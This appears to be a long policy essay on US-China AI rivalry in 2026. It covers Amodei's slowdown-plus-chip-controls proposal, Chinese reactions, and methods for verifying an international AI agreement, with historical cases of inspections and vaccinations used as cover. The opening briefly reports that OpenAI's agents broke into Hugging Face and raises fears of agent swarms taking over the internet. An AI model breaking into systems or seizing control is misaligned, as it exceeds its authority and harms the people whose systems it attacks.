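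In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He had two main reasons: AI had been greatly speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. AI companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

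The same essay asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei also wanted the US government to crack down on smuggling, distillation and the use of data centres outside China. He believed these measures, if done well, would slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026).

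Amodei had a safety argument for combining a slowdown with measures to keep the US ahead. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that he told CBS News the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down. If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese ones could catch up, leading to the kind of close race Anthropic had warned about in May. If China was short of chips, the American lead would last longer, and American companies could use some of it to make their models safer. Amodei also thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger in itself, even if everyone kept control of their AI, because the Communist Party could use it for repression and military power.

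Other American writers thought the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated that the country had about nine times as much AI compute as China, and considered this much more important than a few months' lead in research. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, also said a slowdown was possible, but called on the government to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

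A sincere person could easily support both a slowdown and chip controls, but the combination looks much worse to the Chinese government. American companies would slow down voluntarily and could speed up again whenever they liked, while Chinese companies would slow down because they could not get the chips.

Some Western critics saw the same difficulty. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) called the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the world "more asserted than demonstrated" and asked how China would react if America gained an overwhelming advantage. Bauschard also thought the essay contradicted itself by warning that AI may soon escape human control while assuming that the United States will control the AI that gives it the lead. An earlier forum essay, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, criticized Amodei for never discussing the security dilemma. This is also a fair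 criticism of the September proposals, since China may respond to chip controls by speeding up its AI development.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting the hardware it needs. Over time, its supporters came to see China as the most important target. If this account is right, a safety measure became a way to compete with China without anyone having to lie about it, and people in China who see safety as a pretext have some grounds for their view.

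### How China answered

China's Foreign Ministry responded on 14 September, when its spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) describes the response as an objection to Amodei's call to curb China's AI. Stan reported that the Commerce Ministry had also condemned the essay, but this appears to be a mistake. According to Global Times, that ministry was responding to the distillation charge, some days before the essay came out.

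A ruder editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said Amodei really wanted to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the governance of AI. But it also warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". Even the harshest official newspaper used the danger Amodei described as an argument for including China, rather than dismissing it.

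The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, thought Amodei was contradicting himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who used to work with Amodei, said AI companies gain from making their technology sound mysterious and dangerous, because governments then treat them as "strategic infrastructure" and investors value them more highly. He added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously.

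The third expert was Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who had argued that the two countries should work on AI safety together. She said that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. Her reaction matters because an exposed plan would threaten the influence of people like her. She distanced herself from Amodei, but she accused him only of looking after his business, so she could still work with other Americans. She might say something different privately or to another newspaper.

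Chinese engineers were angrier than the professors. In his post, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. According to Zhang, most comments on Chinese technology forums supported him, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". The engineers had closer contact with American AI researchers than anyone else in China, and Zhang thought they were beginning to conclude that only hostility to China motivated the Americans.

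Zhang thinks that Amodei is sincere and that Chinese readers find this hard to believe. She once told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei prefers democracy to authoritarian government, expects AI to bring enormous power, and so wants democracies to have it first. The man was baffled and asked whether that was really all. She wrote that political analysts in Beijing study American companies' balance sheets and opinion polls to work out their leaders' intentions, and look for signs of a coordinated plot. If she is right, stating a motive openly does little to prevent suspicion, because people may reject it as too simple.

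### Would China have objected anyway?

The events of September are only weak evidence that the chip controls made people in China distrust the safety warning, because Beijing would have had good reasons to object even if it were certain that Amodei was sincere. China wants the chips, and the law professor Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that it will not agree to any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place.

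China also stood to gain from objecting. Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington on 24 September, AI was likely to be on the agenda, and a public complaint about containment might win concessions with almost no downside. Chinese state media had been making similar complaints since at least early 2025, well before Anthropic proposed any slowdown.

Chinese responses in June and September give some support to the idea that the chip controls mattered. When Anthropic proposed a joint pause in June, the Fudan researchers wrote mainly about the share listing and the practical obstacles. In September, when Amodei proposed a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay, the main complaint was that the US was trying to contain China. You would expect this change if the controls had led critics to suspect hostility rather than greed. But university researchers wrote the June response, while a ministry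 and a nationalist newspaper wrote the September ones. The September essay also appeared just before a summit, with endorsements from Altman and Elon Musk, and after a summer in which Chinese state media had turned against Anthropic. Any of these might explain the difference.

The American government's behaviour does not fit well with the claim that AI safety was a pretext for US dominance. If it were, you would expect Washington to welcome Amodei's call for a slowdown that kept America ahead. Instead, Trump said on 14 September that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger. He wanted to keep the lead because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times. Xiang told Global Times that Amodei's position reflected the views of certain US officials. Xiang was right about the wish to stay ahead, but Trump plainly did not want the slowdown.

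The reaction in China was also mostly verbal. On 15 September, a day after the editorial, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries "should go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, ABC News reported. Later that month the two governments agreed to hold regular talks and set up the channel for reporting AI incidents. China could have given up those talks to show its distrust, but it did not.

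The engineers' anger is harder to explain as bargaining, since Liu had nothing to negotiate. It may be the best evidence from 2026 that mixing safety with rivalry damages trust. But censors left Liu's post up and a state-owned news outlet covered it sympathetically, so the authorities could at least tolerate the public mood that Zhang observed.

### What a secret plan would add

Careful Chinese readers learned little about Amodei's motives from his essay. He had long supported chip controls, and either a sincere safety advocate or someone seeking dominance could have written it. In the worked example of trust between rivals, a leaked sabotage plan was six times as likely to come from a state seeking dominance as from a sincere one. The corresponding ratio for the essay must be much closer to one.

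A better test of American motives would be whether the United States offered to relax its controls once China accepted a joint limit on AI that both sides could check. If it mainly wanted the lead, it would keep the controls regardless. Salib's proposal is closer to such an offer, since he would have Washington use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Amodei predicts a wider American lead over three to five years, with no condition that China could meet to end that period.

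Restraint by American companies would also be evidence. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is a start, although Chinese officials may not find it very reassuring if the evaluators are American too. By early December Amodei had written a second essay on slowing down. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it proposed laws requiring tests, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such laws would partly meet the demand Yuyuan Tantian's writers made in August, that Washington first show its own companies were subject to strict rules.

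A secret plan to disable Chinese projects would be different because it would contradict what the planners had said in public. In May Anthropic wrote that it hoped for "peaceful relations between China and the world", and it asked for policies that Beijing could see coming and argue about. If documents showed that a company or government had offered such assurances while preparing sabotage, Chinese officials would have reason to doubt everything else it had told them. Nobody caught Anthropic in such a deception in 2026, so the year's events cannot show how much damage one would do.

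We also can't safely assume that Beijing would react to a sabotage plan as it did in September, only more strongly. If it was mainly angry about chips, it might complain less in public about a plan that left its chip supply alone, while becoming far more alarmed in private.

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about whether distrust of a planner spreads to other people. Liu distrusted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, and Zhang saw a similar suspicion of American AI researchers generally. Chinese officials were more selective. They condemned Amodei but continued to negotiate with the US government, and within a month state television was broadcasting Geoffrey Hinton's case for cooperation. They could do this because Amodei was a private citizen and the US president disagreed with him about slowing down. If a unilateral plan came from the US government itself, Chinese officials could not separate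 the planner from the government they were negotiating with.

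## What would exposure do to verification?

A government that uncovered an American plan to disable its AI projects could stop trusting American promises and still want an agreement, provided it could check for itself what the Americans were building. In the worked example of a leaked plan, verification saved the agreement only if it failed less than about 7 per cent of the time. But to check on each other, the two sides would have to reveal where their computers are, and might have to allow the other side's equipment into the buildings that house them. Both steps are harder to accept when the other side has been planning to wreck those computers.

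There is no AI treaty to verify yet, only proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The draft relies heavily on verification because the parties would not trust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describe how such checks might work.

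### Ways to check an AI agreement

Nearly all the proposals start by counting chips. A company can copy an algorithm onto a thumb drive, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and people can find and count those. If inspectors can account for nearly all of a country's AI chips and what they were doing, little computing power is left for a secret project. Baker and colleagues divide the work into four checks: whether the reported computing happened as reported, whether it complied with the rules, whether the known data centres did any unreported computing, and whether any large data centres are missing from the list. A cheater has to beat only one check, so the system is roughly as good as its weakest check.

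Each government would begin by declaring who owns large clusters of chips, where the clusters are and what they have been running. Inspectors could then check specific claims, which is far easier than proving that a country has no secret data centre, though a declaration alone would not catch anyone. Because the declaration reveals the location and size of its sites, the government has to trust that nobody will use the list to plan an attack. It would let the other side test more valuable secrets, such as training code and model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model), only with technology that keeps them hidden.

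Satellites and spies can look for sites that a government has not declared. They need no permission, so the country being watched does not have to trust the observer. Infrared images may help find a hidden data centre, although one underground or underwater could escape them. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies know how to build underwater, and a spy or whistleblower in one of them might reveal the project. But an outsider usually can't see what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues concluded that a state's own monitoring could not, by itself, reliably verify compliance with AI rules.

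Inspectors on site could confirm that the declared chips are where they should be, track samples of them from manufacture to disposal, and check for hidden rooms during construction. Tamper-evident cameras could watch the machines between visits. The host has to let inspectors see the inside of the building and whatever else is there, and trust that they are not gathering information for an attack. Partly for this reason, host countries have escorted nuclear inspectors for decades.

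Finding out what the chips did is harder. The most direct method would use security features inside the chips. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. With more development, a chip could sign a record of every model it helped to train, showing which code and data were used. This would give inspectors a fuller view than any other method. But the owner would have to believe the chip had no hidden function, and Harack and colleagues think that may be extremely difficult to prove. Chip companies guard their designs closely, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

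A more drastic version would make chips slow down unless they regularly received a new licence from the inspecting side. This would soon make chips in a secret data centre useless, but the inspecting side could also disable a legal data centre by withholding licences. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspecting side see each licence without being able to refuse it.

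Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. A network tap could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors could record how much power the chips draw. If a company declared a small training job but its chips used enough power for a large one, inspectors would question the declaration. Trusted computers could also repeat random parts of the declared work to check whether the results match. The owner would still reveal its traffic or power use, and would have to trust that the devices do nothing else.

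Baker and colleagues warn that someone could design such devices with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They recommend simple, published designs that both sides have examined, and using the same model of device in both countries. The owner could scan the devices, take a random sample apart, and keep them all offline so the rival could not send a command to many of them at once.

Harack and colleagues also propose a neutral data centre that both sides would jointly build and guard. When the owner's machines do a piece of work, they would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes what the data were without revealing them. Later the owner would bring the data to the centre, where software would confirm that the data match the string, test them against the rules, and release only the verdict. This would also protect the inspecting side, because a test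 of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who had seen the test could train a model to pass it. Each side has to believe that the other cannot break into the centre's computers.

A secret project also needs people who can keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors credited by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 credited by Google for Gemini. Inspectors could interview a project's staff, or meet them regularly and offer rewards and anonymity to anyone who reports a violation. This could catch almost any kind of cheating, including attempts to tamper with the sensors. But the government would have to let foreigners meet its most important engineers, and trust them to ask about the treaty rather than try to recruit the engineers. The method may also work less well as AI takes over more of the engineering, because a smaller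 team has fewer people who might talk.

### Inspection that helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, does not fully explain why states spend so much on weapons when they could agree to spend less. A state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere they like. If this openness had no drawbacks, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and whatever each side ultimately wanted. But an inspector who confirms that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

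In their model, state B might arm in secret, and state A wants to prevent it. The more B opens up, the more likely A is to catch any cheating. Openness also improves A's prospects in a war, because A knows more about its target. A workable deal therefore has a floor and a ceiling:

- **The floor:** A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B would expect to lose by trying it.
- **The ceiling:** Add what A could gain by turning on B with the information from inspections to what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming. If the sum is greater than everything the two sides have to divide, no bargain can keep them both in the deal.

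Suppose, to use invented numbers, that A needs inspections that give it at least a 60 per cent chance each year of catching B if B cheats. B can safely allow inspections thorough enough to give A a chance of up to 80 per cent, so any level from 60 to 80 per cent suits both. Now suppose A develops a weapon that makes the floor plan of a data centre much more useful, and B's limit drops to 50 per cent. No level of inspection is now both thorough enough for A and safe enough for B, although neither has cheated.

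Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in several negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces because they might reveal weaknesses. France would not accept broad limits without inspections because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreements of the period covered the building of large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also limited weapons that each superpower could watch from outside.

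The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman contrast making fissile material, which takes a few large plants and a lot of time, with turning it into a bomb, which people can do quickly in a small building. Training the largest AI models is more like making the material, and research on better algorithms is more like building the bomb. Scher and colleagues want to restrict both training and research, so their draft would need some of the more intrusive inspections.

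Inspections are also much more sensitive at a data centre that handles military work as well as commercial AI. Harack and colleagues advise governments to start separating the two now, before any treaty requires it.

### When a map becomes a target list

In Coe and Vaynman's model, verification depends on how much A could gain by attacking with the information it has, not on whether A is friendly. A leaked memo in which an American official hopes for dominance should therefore do little damage to verification, but a leaked plan with working tools for disabling data centres would do a lot, because it would show B that A can turn information into an attack.

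Suppose the United States and China have declared their data centres, exchanged inspectors and installed sensors, and Beijing then discovers such a plan. The planners would have needed to know where the chips are, how the buildings are laid out, which sites are backups, and what equipment the sites share. The agreement would have supplied much of this information. Using one simple device everywhere is meant as a precaution, but any flaw that both sides had missed would be present in every data centre.

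Beijing would then have to protect itself. It might move some chips to undeclared sites, keep inspectors out of certain halls, or disconnect the sensors until its engineers had taken them apart. A frightened government would do these things, but so would one that was cheating, and American inspectors who found undeclared chips could not easily tell which they were dealing with. Similarly, nobody could be sure why Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors in the 1990s. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, the agreement would need more monitoring while Beijing could accept less, because a government that wants a hidden reserve of chips has more reason to cheat and so needs closer watching.

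Beijing would also want to see much more of America's data centres than before, while showing less of its own. Washington might accept unequal inspections because it had been caught, but if it denied that the plan was official policy, accepting them would look like an admission that it was.

The damage would probably be smaller for the biggest data centres. Some use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and rivals already know where many of them are. Harack and colleagues point out that there is no trade-off if spies already know everything an inspection would reveal. Exposure would mostly affect what satellites can't show, such as small sites, spare capacity and the insides of buildings, as well as any arrangement that gives the rival physical access to the machines.

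Baker and colleagues briefly considered whether a list of data centres could serve as a list of military targets. They noted that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and suggested that deterrence and physical protection could reduce the risk. The comparison is reassuring about missile strikes, since everyone would know who had launched them, but less so about sabotage. States often cannot tell who has attacked their computers, and a threat to retaliate does not deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

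Harack and colleagues suggest putting some data centres in containers that a government could move to secret locations. Equipment would monitor the chips without revealing where they were. This might suit an army with a modest number of chips, but it would hardly work for a data centre the size of a small city. They present the idea as a subject for research.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip

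China has already accused the American company Nvidia of selling it chips that can be shut down remotely. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20 chips it sold there. According to the regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already contained mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

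The point about lawmakers was correct. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* links the summons to the Chip Security Act. The bill, introduced in both houses of Congress that May, would require location tracking in AI chips under export restrictions. Nvidia denied the rest. CTV News quoted a spokesperson as saying its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of ‘Kill Switches’ in AI Chips* (Sun, 2025) reports that the following week the company also denied that its chips contained "kill switches".

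The regulator's statement relied on what Americans had said and mentioned nothing that Chinese engineers had found in a chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Beijing may also have had commercial reasons to complain. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said this would keep China "addicted" to American technology. A government that heard this might well want its companies to buy fewer American chips, whether or not it feared sabotage.

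The dispute is therefore weak evidence of how frightened Chinese officials were, but it does show that a public bill and some reported remarks were enough to prompt an official accusation. It also concerned location tracking, which a treaty might need. Washington wanted the tracking to enforce its export controls, and inspectors could use it to check that nobody had moved chips to a secret site. A Chinese official would have reason to ask which purpose came first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives some further reason to ask, because it notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong cybersecurity can preserve the American lead.

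If a real plan to disable Chinese hardware were exposed, a denial like Nvidia's would be much less credible, and the company would struggle to prove it. China could insist on using only its own chips, such as Huawei's. American inspectors would then have to decide whether to believe records signed by Huawei's chips, which would be just as hard to check.

### Verification for rivals that expect the worst

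People who design verification can fairly reply that they never assumed good faith. Baker and colleagues considered a government that gets its chip designers, factories, cloud companies and AI developers to deceive inspectors together. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the number of chips needed, and that a treaty might have to cover even secret military uses of AI. On this view, a leaked plan would only confirm what the designers already allowed for.

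Plan A is the most detailed attempt to design an AI agreement that doesn't depend on trust. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released it in July 2026 as a description of the best course the United States could take. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, calls the deal "trustless", meaning that each side should benefit even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

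The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would trace existing ones through customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where auditors from the rival country would check that the monitoring equipment was working. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China would hide the other 1.5 per cent and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it could. It calculates that this secret effort would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That figure is already based on the worst assumption about China's motives, so new evidence of bad intentions would not change it.

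Plan A also provides for the deal's collapse. Kill switches, or the placement of new data centres in third countries, would let each government destroy chips the other had added since the agreement. This differs greatly from a secret plan to disable a rival's hardware, even if the engineering is similar, because both governments would have agreed to it and would be equally exposed.

Exposure could even increase demand for verification. A government that has discovered a plan to disable its data centres has a strong reason to want auditors inside its rival's data centres.

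This reply is strong for a system that is already running, but weaker for one the two sides still have to build. Plan A needs both governments to list their chips and gather them in known buildings before they get the full benefit of monitoring. If Beijing discovered a sabotage plan halfway through, it would have revealed where its chips were and received little in return. Revealing a few sites at a time would reduce each side's loss, but it would also give the sabotage plan more time to leak.

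The reply also addresses one kind of distrust better than the other. With good monitoring, A does not have to trust B to keep the agreement. But monitoring doesn't remove B's fear of what A will do with the information, and a sabotage plan would confirm that fear. Baker and colleagues propose precautions against hostile inspectors and rigged devices, but say securing the devices would be challenging.

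Verification also doesn't make a government stay in a treaty. Astral Codex Ten describes the collapse of the deal as the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had inspections and drew on decades of experience. Russia still suspended its participation in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026.

### Which methods would survive

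Verification methods that need no consent, or that use equipment the inspected side can take apart, would survive exposure best. Methods that depend on the rival's people or on chips made by the rival's companies would do worst.

| Method | After exposure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Continues without consent | In use, but shows little of what chips compute |
| Declarations of sites | Holds for large sites, doubtful for small ones and backups | Needs agreement more than technology |
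| Visits by the rival's inspectors | Likely to shrink | Nuclear treaties offer a model |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whistleblowing may continue, interviews likely to suffer | Available soonest, reliability unclear |
| Jointly built sensors and network taps | Could survive if both sides can examine them | Needs development and testing |
| Monitoring inside the rival's chips | Unlikely to survive | Existing features suit commercial use |
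| Chips that need the rival's permission to run | Survives only if both sides hold equal power | Not ready |
| Neutral data centre | Uncertain, since both sides' secrets would pass through it | Nobody has built one |

If an employee revealed the plan, this would show that whistleblowing works as a verification method. But both governments would then have reason to watch their engineers more closely and keep them away from foreigners, which would make another report less likely.

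Estimates of when the technical methods will be ready differ. Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing if an agreement began immediately, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough. They thought separate monitoring devices might take as little as several months to design and install, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology for Plan A one to two years away. Scher and colleagues wrote in the July 2026 conference version of their draft that the monitoring technology would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, though progress in AI could weaken it. These estimates may differ partly because they concern different agreements, since it is easier to check that a large training run has stopped than exactly how a developer is conducting it.

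Confidential computing is the furthest along. OpenMined, a non-profit, has run a demonstration with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which the participants inspected the code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thought this approach was ready for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on it against a determined United States or China. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related security technology. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, if they proved insecure, would cost about $120 billion.

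Sensors and taps have the best chance of surviving a scandal while still showing what the chips are doing, but they need far more testing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which people acting as adversaries try to defeat a whole system of checks. Installation would also be a large job, because precise measurements might require a device for every chip, or millions in all.

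The effect of exposure therefore depends heavily on when it happens. If both countries had already built and tested their own copies of the same sensors, a leak might end some visits and interviews while the main checks continued. If the plan came out in the next year or two, their engineers would probably stop working together before finishing the sensors. The governments would then have to rely on satellites, spies and the occasional whistleblower. They could still agree to limit the number of very large data centres, as naval powers once agreed to limit battleships, but neither could be confident about what the other was training in them.

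## What happened when earlier programmes were exposed as cover?

The United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for listening to Saddam Hussein's security forces, and ran a vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. It also secretly put a weakness into an international encryption standard. Nobody has yet caught a government using AI inspections to prepare sabotage, so people's reactions to these three discoveries are the best historical evidence on whether distrust spreads beyond the planners.

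### Eavesdropping through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that UNSCOM borrowed its inspectors from more than 40 countries and for years relied on handouts, especially from Washington. People widely assumed that some inspectors had worked in intelligence. UNSCOM could not check, and had no special reason to, since its job was to find what Iraq was hiding. Its deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, pointed out that it could not get chemical weapons experts from the Red Cross.

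The eavesdropping began as part of the inspections. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law defected to Jordan, and the information that followed showed how much Iraq had been lying. UNSCOM began to study how Iraq moved and hid its weapons. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, suggested carrying radio scanners to eavesdrop, and UNSCOM's Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the idea in 1996. Couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. Some recordings contained warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming.

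In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the intercepts to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to a Washington Post story reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, the United States gave UNSCOM's two top officials whatever was relevant to their work and kept the rest, including material that might help destabilise Saddam's government. American officials called this extra information a bonus. UNSCOM could not tell whether it was receiving everything relevant, and its staff grew so suspicious that the Americans invited them to look at the raw intercepts.

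Keeping the two purposes apart would have been hard even with good intentions. The elite troops who moved Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. Ekeus said he had realised that spying on one activity could lead to charges of spying on the other. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described, in which information that proves compliance also helps an attacker.

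Another operation is much harder to defend. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. According to Springer's summary of the report in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the antennas picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the operation, and the information had nothing to do with banned weapons. The White House and the State Department refused to comment directly.

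These reports probably did not end the inspections, because the first detailed newspaper stories appeared in January 1999, after the inspectors had left. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to the Arms Control Association. It let the inspectors return in November but obstructed them, and they left just before American and British air strikes in December. Iraq had always accused the Americans of spying, and the stories gave it proof.

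However, Iraq did not need the newspapers to learn about the spying. It was intercepting the inspectors' calls and faxes, and knew by early 1998 at the latest that UNSCOM was working with Israeli intelligence. Saddam may have obstructed the inspections in the late 1990s to protect the security forces that kept him alive. If so, the spying may have helped to wreck the inspections, even though the public scandal came too late to do so. But the spying cannot explain all of Iraq's obstruction, because Iraq had been hiding weapons programmes since 1991, before anyone carried a scanner.

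Public exposure had a clearer effect on what came next. Inter Press Service reported that the stories had badly damaged the inspectors' credibility and the United States and Britain could not push for a return to the old arrangement. But both sides still needed inspections, because Iraq could not get sanctions lifted until someone verified that its weapons were gone. A UN panel advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible. It also wanted monitoring that was "if anything, more intrusive" than before.

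In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, though the Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, set out his rules in *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today. Governments could give the inspectors intelligence but would get nothing in return, and a single specialist would receive it and judge its quality. UNSCOM's staff would have to compete with outsiders for jobs, and Blix promised to dismiss anyone he found working for another agency. He kept UNSCOM's right to immediate, unrestricted access.

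The rules were sensible, but they did not get the inspectors into Iraq. CNN's *Iraq* (2002) reported that the inspectors returned on 27 November 2002, for the first time in four years. By then the United States was threatening to invade.

An AI inspectorate with a hidden second use would closely resemble UNSCOM, including the rigged cameras, but China's position is very different from Iraq's. Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the Security Council could impose and redesign inspections without its agreement. If China expelled inspectors after a similar scandal, it could veto any Council resolution ordering it to accept new ones.

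### The CIA's vaccination drive in Pakistan

In 2010 the CIA began to suspect that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with a sample from his sister, who had died in Boston. The agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them about the espionage. In March 2011 they started giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the wealthy suburb where the compound stood. A nurse reportedly got inside, but it is still unclear whether anyone obtained DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July the *Guardian* exposed the vaccination drive as cover.

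The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. The *Guardian* story did not support that claim, and the vaccine was genuine as far as anyone knows. But the story did show that a vaccinator might be working for the CIA, and the Taliban used it to make all their accusations more believable. A religious edict of June 2012 named Afridi as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

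*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect on vaccination using a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. It counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card. Most Pakistani children who get a first polio dose get it within three months of birth, so the parents of a child born in 2010 had usually decided before the CIA's cover programme was exposed, while the parents of a child born after July 2011 decided knowing about it.

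Many other things changed in Pakistan during those years, so simply comparing older and younger children would be misleading. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore also compared districts. They used each district's 2008 vote for a coalition of Islamist parties, whose supporters tended to sympathise with the Taliban, to estimate how receptive it would be to the propaganda. Then they tested whether vaccination fell more between the older and younger children in districts where the coalition had done well. Anything that affected the whole country equally, such as economic growth, does not affect this comparison.

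Vaccination did fall further there. For each standard deviation of extra support for the Islamist parties, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The fall was 5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Those are declines of 12 to 20 per cent from the average rates. The journal version, *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022), compares districts near the top of the range of Islamist support with those near the bottom, and finds a relative decline of 23 to 39 per cent.

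Vaccination rates for polio and the combined vaccine fell about three percentage points more among girls than among boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls in particular. Polio cases also rose. A one-standard-deviation increase in support for Islamists was associated with about 0.8 more cases per district, roughly doubling the average.

The distrust also extended to doctors, whether or not they had any connection with Afridi. In the districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult formal medical workers and more likely to go to spiritualists, homeopaths and others.

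Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann made a reasonable case that parents were refusing vaccines, and not that vaccinators had stopped coming. Government records show that the number of vaccination drives followed a similar pattern in more and less Islamist districts. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began in July 2012, at the very end of the period when the children in the main sample were born. Before the scandal, vaccination had followed similar trends in both groups of districts.

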